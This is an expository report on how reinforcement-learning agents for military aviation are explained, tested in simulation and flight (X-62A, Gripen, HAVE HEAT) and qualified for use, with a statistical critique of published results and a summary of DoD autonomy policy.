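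An operator's trust in an agent is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability in the situation at hand. Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 | 8 | 82 |
| With explanations | 78 | 18 | 80 |

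With explanations, the operator accepts 96 recommendations instead of 78 and would probably report more trust in the agent. But the operator also accepts 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations and makes slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Researchers who only asked people how much they trusted the agent would count this as a success.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 97 participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

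The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple game. Each time, it had to attack one of four targets. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them when it or its allies suffered damage. Participants predicted each target before seeing the agent's choice. One group received no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars (charts of the reward decomposition for each action) and one saw both.

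At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The study reports no effect sizes, but its test statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. On the same assumption, participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The corresponding difference for saliency maps was about 0.3, which could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The last two comparisons include people who saw both explanations, so they do not show the effect of either explanation alone.

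The reward bars also revealed a fault that did not show in the agent's actions. The agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had another choice, yet it often predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its values while still trying random actions, some of which hit allies, and it kept predicting these accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only 8 of the 124 participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen reward bars. Most people who saw the bars missed the fault.

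Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. When the agent made a choice that people found counter-intuitive, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In three other decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the people with none made the best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly assumed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, the enemies' health and which units were friendly, and chose the wrong target. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions.

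Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, also report that the combined explanation imposed a disproportionately high mental workload. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each later one, whereas an entire AlphaDogfight match could last at most five minutes. The group with both explanations still ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

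### Explanations that include the agent's predictions

No single explanation had worked best in every situation. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State suspected that people struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent lacked one too, so they built an agent that plans ahead.

The agent plays Tug of War, a custom game made with StarCraft II. In each round, both sides can buy buildings that produce troops, which then march along one of two lanes towards the enemy's base. Before buying anything, the agent predicts which states could follow over the next two rounds and estimates its chance of winning from each. These predictions form a search tree, which the researchers could display as an explanation.

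Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, showed the agent to 22 students who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Half saw only the agent's estimated value for each action. The other half also saw the predicted states and could explore further into the tree. The students who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 students who saw the predictions made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 in the other group.

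Some of this difference may exist because the larger explanation contains more to comment on, and the count doesn't measure how many statements were correct. The faults students reported are better evidence. Students who saw only the values mostly objected to the agent's strategy, such as its leaving money unspent. Those who saw the predictions could compare them with what happened next, and some identified specific errors, such as a wrong forecast of the enemy's troops.

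The same display could also mislead people. In an earlier study with 11 students, several became certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base. The explanation could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two states ahead. An officer who made the same mistake might commit forces to support a plan that the agent would abandon in the next round.

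In the later study, 10 of the 21 students whose screens the researchers could review moved or enlarged the tree but never opened more of it. Many users may therefore miss a fault that the first view leaves out.

### The military after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why it happened and how they could improve. Dodge and colleagues adapted these questions for a person assessing an agent. The assessor first writes down what the agent should do, then watches what it does, studies the explanation and suggests changes. Writing this down first discourages the assessor from accepting whatever the agent does.

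In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method on 65 strategy-game players without AI training. Everyone saw the same Tug of War game and explanation, which contained ten known faults. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some that people in trial sessions could hardly see. Thirty-three participants followed the review. They answered questions about what the agent had done and why, finished each part of the explanation before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 searched in any order and answered fewer questions.

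| Average per participant | With review | Without review | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% | 1.12 |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% | 0.51 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect. Khanna and colleagues also write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of faults found was about three times as high with the review.

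The participants who followed the review spent significantly longer on the task, which may account for part of their success. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the workload questionnaire. Both groups had the explanation, so the experiment shows the benefit of a structured review, not of the explanation.

Participants who followed the review reported an average of 13 problems, of which only about 2 matched known faults. Some of the others may have been repeats or real problems that were not among the known faults, but a developer would have to check them all. The researchers had told all participants that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. People who study only an agent's failures may later overrule it when it is right, but the experiment did not test for this.

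### Checking an agent's predictions with CHECKLIST

People searching a tree by eye can examine only a small part of it. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, automated the search by adapting CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software, to the Tug of War agent. A tester writes a rule that describes an impossible or suspicious prediction, and the program finds every case in the agent's search trees. Bases in the game cannot regain health, for example, so one rule looks for transitions in which

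$$h_{\text{after}} > h_{\text{before}}$$

Another kind of rule swaps the two lanes and checks whether the agent's predictions swap too. Saldiran and colleagues' dogfight study similarly compares mirrored situations.

The agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other learned agents. Its developers applied the rules to one game it had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, the health of the enemy's base in the top lane rose by more than 5 points out of a maximum of 2,000. The agent also predicted troops called immortals in 663 states where no building could have produced them. Of these errors, 611 occurred at the last decision before it lost. The agent rarely used immortals, and the developers suspect it had too little experience with them.

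A win rate would not have revealed any of these errors. However, Lam and colleagues describe only one lost game and do not compare it with games the agent won, so it is unclear whether the errors caused the defeat. The agent may also make many impossible predictions in games it wins easily.

Lam and colleagues then gave the tool to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but did not know the game. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules and produced 126. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described conditions that usually hold and 16 rested on mistaken assumptions. About two-thirds of the usable rules were new rather than adapted from examples the students had received.

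The study had no comparison group, so it has no effect size. It shows that people with AI training can quickly learn to write useful rules, but not that they find more faults this way than by watching replays. The number of rules is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested the agent. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly about the permitted range of a few quantities, while another wrote 13 that covered 10 of the 15 kinds of error the researchers identified.

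This form of CHECKLIST requires an agent that plans using a tree of predicted states that people can read. Many combat policies trained with PPO or SAC choose an action directly, without building a tree. A tester could still write rules about their actions, such as requiring a policy to mirror its turn when the situation is mirrored, but would have no predicted states to check.

### Measuring trust in the cockpit

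The Oregon State experiments used students and game players, none of whom had to make a combat decision with the agent's help. Dodge and colleagues asked some participants whether they would let the agent decide for them. Their answers show how willing people are to rely on an agent, but not whether they would rely on it at the right times.

Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that included the AlphaDogfight Trials, tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. In 2021 DARPA described tests at the University of Iowa in which a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer while sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out control inputs generated by an AI, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the aircraft. The announcement gave no results on trust.

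Unlike a questionnaire, physical measurements do not interrupt the pilot, but they are hard to interpret. A pilot may be calm because of justified trust or because they have not noticed a danger. To measure calibration, researchers would need to include manoeuvres they know are unsound and see whether the pilot becomes more alert or takes over. To test an explanation, they would also need to compare pilots who receive it with pilots who do not.

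### Developers, testers, operators and investigators

Explanations can expose faults that a win rate doesn't show, but they can also slow people down and make them certain of false conclusions. How much each effect matters depends on who is using the explanation and how much time they have.

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for developers. They can spend days on a single lost game and check a suspected fault by changing the training and running the agent again, so an explanation may save them time even if it produces several false leads for every real fault. Showing them more detail is less risky because they know how the agent works and are less likely to imagine a plan it cannot have.

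A tester advising on whether to use a policy also needs to know how many faults the review missed. Researchers can measure this when they already know the faults, as with the ten in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. If each of five reviewers has a 23 per cent chance of finding a particular fault and they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is $0.77^5$, or about 27 per cent. The real figure could be higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. One of the ten was missed by everyone who worked without the review. A review that finds no faults is therefore weak evidence that a policy has none.

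The experiments give more reason for caution when explanations are meant for operators. A pilot or commander may have only seconds to accept or overrule a decision, and the most detailed explanation sometimes made people's predictions worse even when they had eight minutes. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people who do not need them can ignore them. In combat, it may be more useful to teach operators beforehand where the policy tends to fail and to warn them when such a situation arises. Finding out whether this reduces over-reliance would require a test with experienced operators, realistic time limits and an agent that is sometimes wrong.

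Investigators who examine a decision after an accident or a lost battle have time, but they already know the outcome, which can make a mistaken explanation seem convincing. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a web tool for reviewing a mission that a person and an agent carried out together. The tool plays synchronized video from both points of view, marks the moments when the agent's behaviour changed, and lets the person ask a language model about them. In one example, an agent continues to chop wood after its human partner has collected enough to build a house, and the person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in.

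An agent that follows a decision tree has a definite phase that a record can show. A neural network may have nothing equivalent, and a language model could give a plausible explanation that does not describe how the network reached its decision. Investigators can guard against this by rerunning the decision without the supposed cause, if the aircraft or simulator has saved the policy's exact inputs, any memory carried from earlier steps and the version of the network in use.

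## Flight tests of agents trained in simulation

A flight test can show whether a policy trained in a simulator works in a real aircraft. Most published tests combine a real aircraft with simulated weapons, and some also simulate the enemy or the sensor data, so their value depends on which parts were real. Flights can expose unexpected differences from the simulator, but they are expensive and rarely numerous enough to measure how often a policy fails.

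### Where the simulator and the aircraft differ

An experiment with a small drone shows several sources of the simulation-to-reality gap. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) used PPO to train a policy that intercepts other drones. The policy sets the throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second, using one camera and measurements of the drone's own motion. In training, coming within 3 metres of the target counted as an interception.

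A simulator calculates an aircraft's motion from aerodynamic coefficients, such as how much lift the wing gains as it tilts further into the airflow. The researchers flew the drone three times to estimate these coefficients. The last two flights used the same instrument, but their estimates still differed by 9 per cent for this gain in lift and by 25 per cent for how strongly the elevator pitches the nose.

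Image-processing delay adds a second error. In one simulated flight, the software took 0.06 seconds to find the target in a camera image. If the drone is turning at 30 degrees a second, it rotates 1.8 degrees in that time. The system combines the old image with the drone's new orientation, so its estimate of the target's direction is off by 1.8 degrees. At a range of 100 metres, this is an error of about 3 metres, as large as the interception distance.

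The camera is also noisy. The system estimates distance from the target's apparent width, and a drone 1.7 metres wide takes up about 19 pixels at 100 metres. At that range, the simulator adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, enough to make the target appear to be at 83 or 127 metres. When the researchers trained a policy on the unfiltered measurements, it did not learn to intercept. The final policy therefore receives smoothed estimates, which combine successive measurements with a simple model of the target's motion.

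Real opponents also behave differently from simulated ones. In training, the target was a point that moved steadily or accelerated. In the flight tests, it was a second drone on a rectangular route, and a pilot steered it off course to evade the interceptor.

Domain randomisation, a common remedy for such differences, varies the simulator's settings so that a policy cannot rely on any exact value. The training plan of van Hamersveld and colleagues raised the variation in the drone's parameters to 30 per cent, which is wide enough to cover the disagreement about the elevator. However, randomisation cannot prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

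To test control separately from detection, the researchers first projected a virtual target into the camera image. The target was stationary at first, then moving, and was later replaced by a real drone. Detection was less reliable than they had expected, especially from behind and against a cluttered background. The policy eventually intercepted real, manoeuvring drones, but the team had trained more than 120 policies and discusses only the one that succeeded in flight. The experiment shows that a policy can transfer to a real aircraft, but not how often policies that do well in simulation will transfer.

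### Dogfights with the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, moved to full-scale flight with the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose controls can imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents on it. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot could take control. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, and did not say how large they were.

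The programme had made 21 flights by September 2023. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, reprogrammed the aircraft overnight and changed more than 100,000 lines of software in total. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), they could also load changes while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. Engineers could therefore correct faults quickly, but the 21 flights tested different versions of the AI. An early version's success is weak evidence about the last version, because retraining can introduce new faults.

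In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes flights that progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The AlphaDogfight scoring gave the most damage at 500 feet, so these flights could not test a policy's closest and most damaging shots.

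The agents did not have to find their opponent. In The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says that the aircraft received "perfect state data". He still reports many differences between the flights and the simulation. Errors in locating the opponent are unlikely to have caused these differences. Aerodynamics, delays and the opponent's behaviour are more plausible causes.

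Two pilots on board could disengage the AI, and Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, says the agents did not violate the training rules. The software also had "safety trips", a form of run-time assurance that enforced flight limits and helped avoid collisions. The fact that the pilots never used the switch does not show how often these automatic limits acted. Even if one unchanged policy had completed all 21 flights without a violation, the result would be compatible with violations on up to 13 per cent of flights.

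Officials withheld the number of wins and losses, citing national security. After flying in the X-62A in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described the AI's recent engagements with an experienced F-16 pilot as "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall*. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Both could be true, since the versions differed. Shield AI's co-founder told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. This figure means little without knowing the opponents, the rules and the share of those engagements that was simulated.

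### Evading a simulated missile in HAVE REMY

In late 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test missile evasion in a project called HAVE REMY. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions. The best advanced to more detailed simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about six flights.

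The aircraft was real, but the missile and the warning of its approach were simulated. After a manual take-off, the crew chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet and handed it control. They took control back once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Because the warning was simulated, the flights provide little evidence about detecting a real missile, although Defense One (2026) writes that the onboard AI "detected the missile".

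The share of missiles evaded would be a poor score, because the project measured transfer and some scenarios were impossible to survive. An agent that is hit in both the simulator and the aircraft may have transferred well, but one that escapes in the simulator and is hit from the same starting conditions in flight has not. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust" transfer over more than 100 test points. The company also describes algorithms that monitor how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance, but it publishes no measured differences between simulation and flight. With at least five agents, 100 test points would average no more than 20 per agent, spread across different scenarios.

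Some manoeuvres surprised the crew. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose towards the aircraft's underside, instead of banking left and pulling up. The crew floated in their seats during the turn, which ended in a dive. The agent may have flown the same way in simulation, where nobody would have felt it, so the manoeuvre is not necessarily a failure of transfer. A developer could decide that it is acceptable in an uncrewed aircraft but not in one with a pilot.

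### Twenty-seven intercepts in HAVE HEAT

The HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026 used real sensor data instead of simulated data. Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that AI agents used live readings from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target. The pod tracks an aircraft's heat without emitting a radar signal. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* identifies the target as a T-38 jet trainer and notes that a safety pilot was on board to take manual control if necessary. Lockheed Martin supplied the agents and announced the results with the Air Force.

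*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. These intercepts are stronger evidence of transfer than flights with perfect data, because sensor errors could affect every command. But New Atlas gives the number of intercepts and not the number of attempts, and Kohler gives no success rate. Neither account defines a successful intercept or describes how hard the T-38 tried to escape.

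Suppose that all attempts succeeded, that they were independent and that the software did not change. The highest failure rate still compatible with 27 successes, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/27} \approx 0.105$$

The simpler $3/n$ rule gives a limit of 11 per cent. An agent that fails one intercept in ten would still have a 6 per cent chance of completing 27 in a row. If the 27 successes came from 30 attempts, the limit would rise to about 24 per cent.

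Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the condition of the sensor and probably the target's pilot, so they are unlikely to be fully independent. In the extreme case where all the intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, the test would contain only eight independent results, and the limit would be 31 per cent.

Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent intercepts without a failure, or 89 flights at the same pace. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 8,900 flights. Testers can look for such rare failures only in simulation, so flights are most valuable for checking whether the simulator predicts what the aircraft does.

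### AI control of standard F-16s

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, but on 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had controlled one of several F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet. The conversions are part of the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme. Engineers added automatic control of the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

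The flights show that an agent can control a modified standard F-16. DARPA's announcement describes no opponent, weapon or score, so the flights provide no evidence of how well the agent would fight.

The converted aircraft will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which focuses on combat beyond visual range. DefenseScoop (2022) reported that AIR would involve several aircraft at once and require agents to work with sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, the programme's manager said the plan is to move from single aircraft to groups.

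### The Gripen flights

The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab had already tested an agent, Centaur, in this kind of combat. Helsing (2025) states that Centaur uses self-play reinforcement learning. The agent flew a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025 and received data from the aircraft's own sensors. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

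The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that by the third flight, Centaur's opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The weapons were simulated, and Centaur told its pilot when to fire. An early-warning aircraft supplied extra target data to both sides. The testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the command data in some runs to test robustness. Removing the data is a useful test, but interpreting it requires knowing how much worse Centaur performed without the data, and the companies did not publish that comparison.

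Three flights without a published win rate are not enough to establish Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling an aircraft during complex missions. The companies also emphasise that the agent gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience in simulation. However, more simulated experience does not correct an error in the simulator, and the agent may learn to depend on the error more heavily.

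| Tests | Opponent or threat | Agent's information about it | Training method named | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Perfect state data | Machine learning | No win rate |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D with simulated weapons | Onboard sensors, early-warning aircraft | Self-play reinforcement learning | No win rate |
| HAVE REMY, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning | None | More than 100 test points |
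| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Live infrared data | None | 27 intercepts |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | None described | None described | None | No score |

Among the accounts of these tests, only Helsing's confirms that reinforcement learning was used. The ACE flights probably used it too, since Pope and colleagues did in the earlier simulated trials, but officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) refer only to "machine learning agents". Reinforcement learning would also suit Lockheed Martin's billions of simulated missile-evasion missions, though the company does not name its method. If an agent also relied on hand-written rules, its success would be weaker evidence that learned policies transfer from simulation to real flight.

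### Why combat beyond visual range is harder to test

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights by September 2026 and names combat beyond visual range as the next step. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a dogfight as a three-dimensional geometric problem governed by the physical limits of aircraft and pilots. Testers can record both flight paths and calculate when either aircraft had the other in its sights.

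At longer range, the result depends much more on who detects whom first, whether jamming works and whether a distant missile would hit. Testers do not fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, so they have to simulate the outcome even when both aircraft are real. If the simulator's missile model exaggerates the weapon's range, an agent trained with the same model will fire too early, and the test will still record a hit. The flight would reveal errors in the simulated aerodynamics but not in the part of the simulator that determines the winner.

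Each engagement also takes longer. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second needs a minute to travel 60 kilometres, during which a target at 250 metres a second can fly 15 kilometres. The agent has to act on incomplete information and may not learn for some time whether a decision was good. *BVR Sim* (Sun, 2026) lists incomplete information among the difficulties, along with long sequences of decisions, the need to conserve speed and altitude, and a limited supply of weapons.

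Even a change of aircraft can affect a policy's performance. Sun trained a policy only on a simulated F-16 and then used it to fly four other types. With low-level controllers adapted to each aircraft, it won an average of 45.5 per cent of its fights. Comparing this with its win rate in the F-16 against the same opponents would show how much the change reduced its performance.

Each added variable multiplies the number of conditions to test. Four starting distances, three levels of jamming and three formations make 36 combinations. Testing each one 27 times would take 972 engagements, or 288 flights at HAVE HEAT's rate of engagements per flight. Even if the agent passed every test, its failure rate in any one combination could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Real jamming would be harder to represent than three set levels, because an enemy's equipment and tactics are partly unknown.

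Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA to manage AIR, acknowledged in the July 2026 announcement that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". He was referring to combat beyond visual range in the confusion of modern warfare. AIR could address these questions by recording the simulator's predictions before each flight, including when each aircraft should detect the other, and then publishing the errors. If the errors were small across varied conditions, testers would have more reason to trust the thousands of simulated engagements that they cannot fly.

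## Procedures for approving a policy before operational use

When a policy has produced good results in simulations, stress tests and flights, an armed force must decide whether those results justify using it. Engineers call the formal collection of this evidence qualification. Approval is a separate decision, made by an official who is responsible for the consequences.

### Seven stages from requirements to use

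*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-stage procedure, funded by the US Army and designed specifically for learned policies. The presentation only names the stages, so the drone examples below are illustrations.

1. **AI and machine-learning requirements.** The user specifies, for instance, how accurately a drone has to deliver a package.
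2. **Algorithm implementation and simulation environment.** Engineers choose an algorithm such as PPO and build a simulated forest.
3. **Reward and cost functions, and safety requirements.** They turn the requirements into numbers, such as a penalty for flying too close to a tree.
4. **Algorithm training.** The agent practises in the simulator.
5. **Trained agent evaluation and validation.** Testers measure its success under normal and disturbed conditions.
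6. **Trained agent comparison and qualification.** They compare agents from different algorithms and decide whether any of them qualifies.
7. **System integration and use.** Engineers install the agent in the drone, and operators start using it.

Developers repeat the process for each algorithm they want to compare, and experience in use leads to new requirements. The presentation does not specify the success rate an agent must reach at stage 6 or the official who decides.

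### Hazard analysis by subtask

The safety part of the process adapts engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a whole system, not just of broken components. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying too close to an obstacle. The analyst then asks how each control action could create a hazard.

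A conventional drone has separate software modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, which an analyst can examine one at a time. A learned policy may do all three with one network. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the policy on the whole mission and splits only the evaluation into subtasks, checking each for four kinds of unsafe action. The dogfight examples in the table are hypothetical.

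| Unsafe action | Drone near a tree | Dogfight |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not avoid the tree | Does not evade a missile |
| Provided in the wrong context | Swerves when there is no obstacle | Fires at a friendly aircraft |
| Provided too early or too late | Turns too late to clear the tree | Pulls up too late |
| Stopped too soon | Straightens out before it is past the tree | Ends its evasion while the missile is still close |

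The fourth group in the 2026 paper also includes manoeuvres that are too weak, and the paper attributes most of the drone's failures to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. A weak turn and a turn that ends early may need different corrections, so testers would do better to record them separately.

Testers then add disturbances such as sensor noise, a partly blocked view, slow controls or wind to each subtask to find out when these actions lead to a loss. If a disturbance causes failures, the developers can restrict where the policy may operate, or change its reward or training and repeat the analysis.

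### The drone demonstration

Senczyszyn and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its package within 0.5 metres of the target. They trained it with PPO for 20 million steps and divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance.

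| Condition | 2025 presentation | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one tree, no wind | 100% success, safe distance kept | 100% success, safe distance violated |
| New obstacle type, no wind | 90% | 90%, with a cluster of three trees |
| Wind, original training | 55% in "heavy wind" | 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s, 40% at 18 m/s |
| Wind, after training with wind | 95% | No result |

The paper and the presentation differ on whether the drone kept a safe distance at baseline and on how strong the wind was when success fell to 55 per cent. The paper calls 9 metres a second medium wind, and its figures are more reliable because it describes the tests in more detail. Only the presentation reports the improvement to 95 per cent, and it gives no wind speed or number of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues write in the paper that the extra training lasted 3 million steps at each wind level, but they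 leave its results for later work.

The paper plots 20 runs in each of three conditions. By the Wilson formula, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84 per cent, and 18 out of 20 with one as high as 97 per cent, so the apparent effect of the new obstacles may be due to chance. The fall to 55 per cent at 9 metres a second is too large to be due to chance, since its interval runs from 34 to 74 per cent, entirely below 84 per cent.

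Senczyszyn and colleagues' evidence does not support their firm conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres a second. The drone failed to keep its required distance from the tree even without wind. At 4.5 metres a second, it succeeded in 95 per cent of runs. If that test also had 20 runs, the drone failed once, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24 per cent.

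Senczyszyn and colleagues also had to derive the subtasks by hand from successful missions, so the list may omit situations that arise only after something has gone wrong, such as recovering from a near-collision. Testing subtasks separately can also miss faults in the transition between them. Each avoidance test started at a fixed distance from the obstacle, but on a full mission an earlier decision might make the drone arrive too fast. Combat is harder to divide into phases because the enemy influences what happens next. The researchers plan to automate the choice of subtasks and acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

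### Earning trust in a planning tool

A planning tool such as AGAMOTTO cannot crash like a vehicle, but its advice can still get people killed. Nagy, an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, proposes a way for a program that recommends courses of action to earn commanders' trust before they use it in war. The proposal, published by the Naval Postgraduate School as *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (2022), has nine stages in three phases.

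In the first phase, the program takes part in tabletop wargames, in which professional players discuss their moves. It supports both sides and the umpires, and records each exchange as a chain of situations and actions. In the second phase, it writes test scripts for engineers who conduct live tests of new equipment, and uses the results to correct assumptions from the wargames. If players assumed a radar could detect a drone at 20 kilometres and the live test shows 12, the program has to revise any plan that relied on the longer range. The program is deployed in the third phase.

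Nagy argues that explanations alone would not persuade a commander to commit large forces. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States had a great deal of information pointing to an attack, but leaders did not trust it enough to act. On this view, which is speculative but plausible, they would not have acted on a well-explained warning from an unproven program either. But a good record can lead commanders to rely too much on a program in situations that its wargames never covered.

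Nagy acknowledges that professional wargames explore possibilities and do not validate courses of action. A high success rate in them is therefore limited evidence that a plan would work. The program would also help umpire the games and would learn from the live tests. A fair evaluation would need independent umpires, as well as games and tests that the program had not learned from. The proposal calls for an extremely high percentage of successful recommendations but sets no figure.

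*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, is more cautious about such broad uses. It examines reinforcement learning for operational-level command, where long processes lead to a few decisions with serious consequences. Broader tasks need more training data and simulation, and their training is harder to define precisely. The researchers found proposed solutions to individual problems but none that dealt with all of them together. They also expect people to distrust a system whose work is too large for them to evaluate.

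Bunch and colleagues recommend that the Defense Department consider starting with smaller problems, which would carry less risk and could help it develop broader systems later. The qualification process suits smaller problems because testers can reasonably divide a drone delivery into three subtasks but would find a campaign much harder to divide. The researchers also warn that the department struggles to attract and keep specialists in reinforcement learning. Any approval procedure depends on these specialists to notice when a simulator or a reward is wrong.

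### Binding rules and advice

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a binding Department of Defense directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reports that the revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group but no major new limits on development.

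All US weapons need extensive testing. An autonomous weapon without an exemption also needs a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapon system directive*. The directive requires weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that this phrase did not appear in the department's policy. The 2023 text also calls for new testing if a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

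The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has published the update, so anyone developing a weapon in December 2026 needs to confirm which text applies. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, but some of them may be classified.

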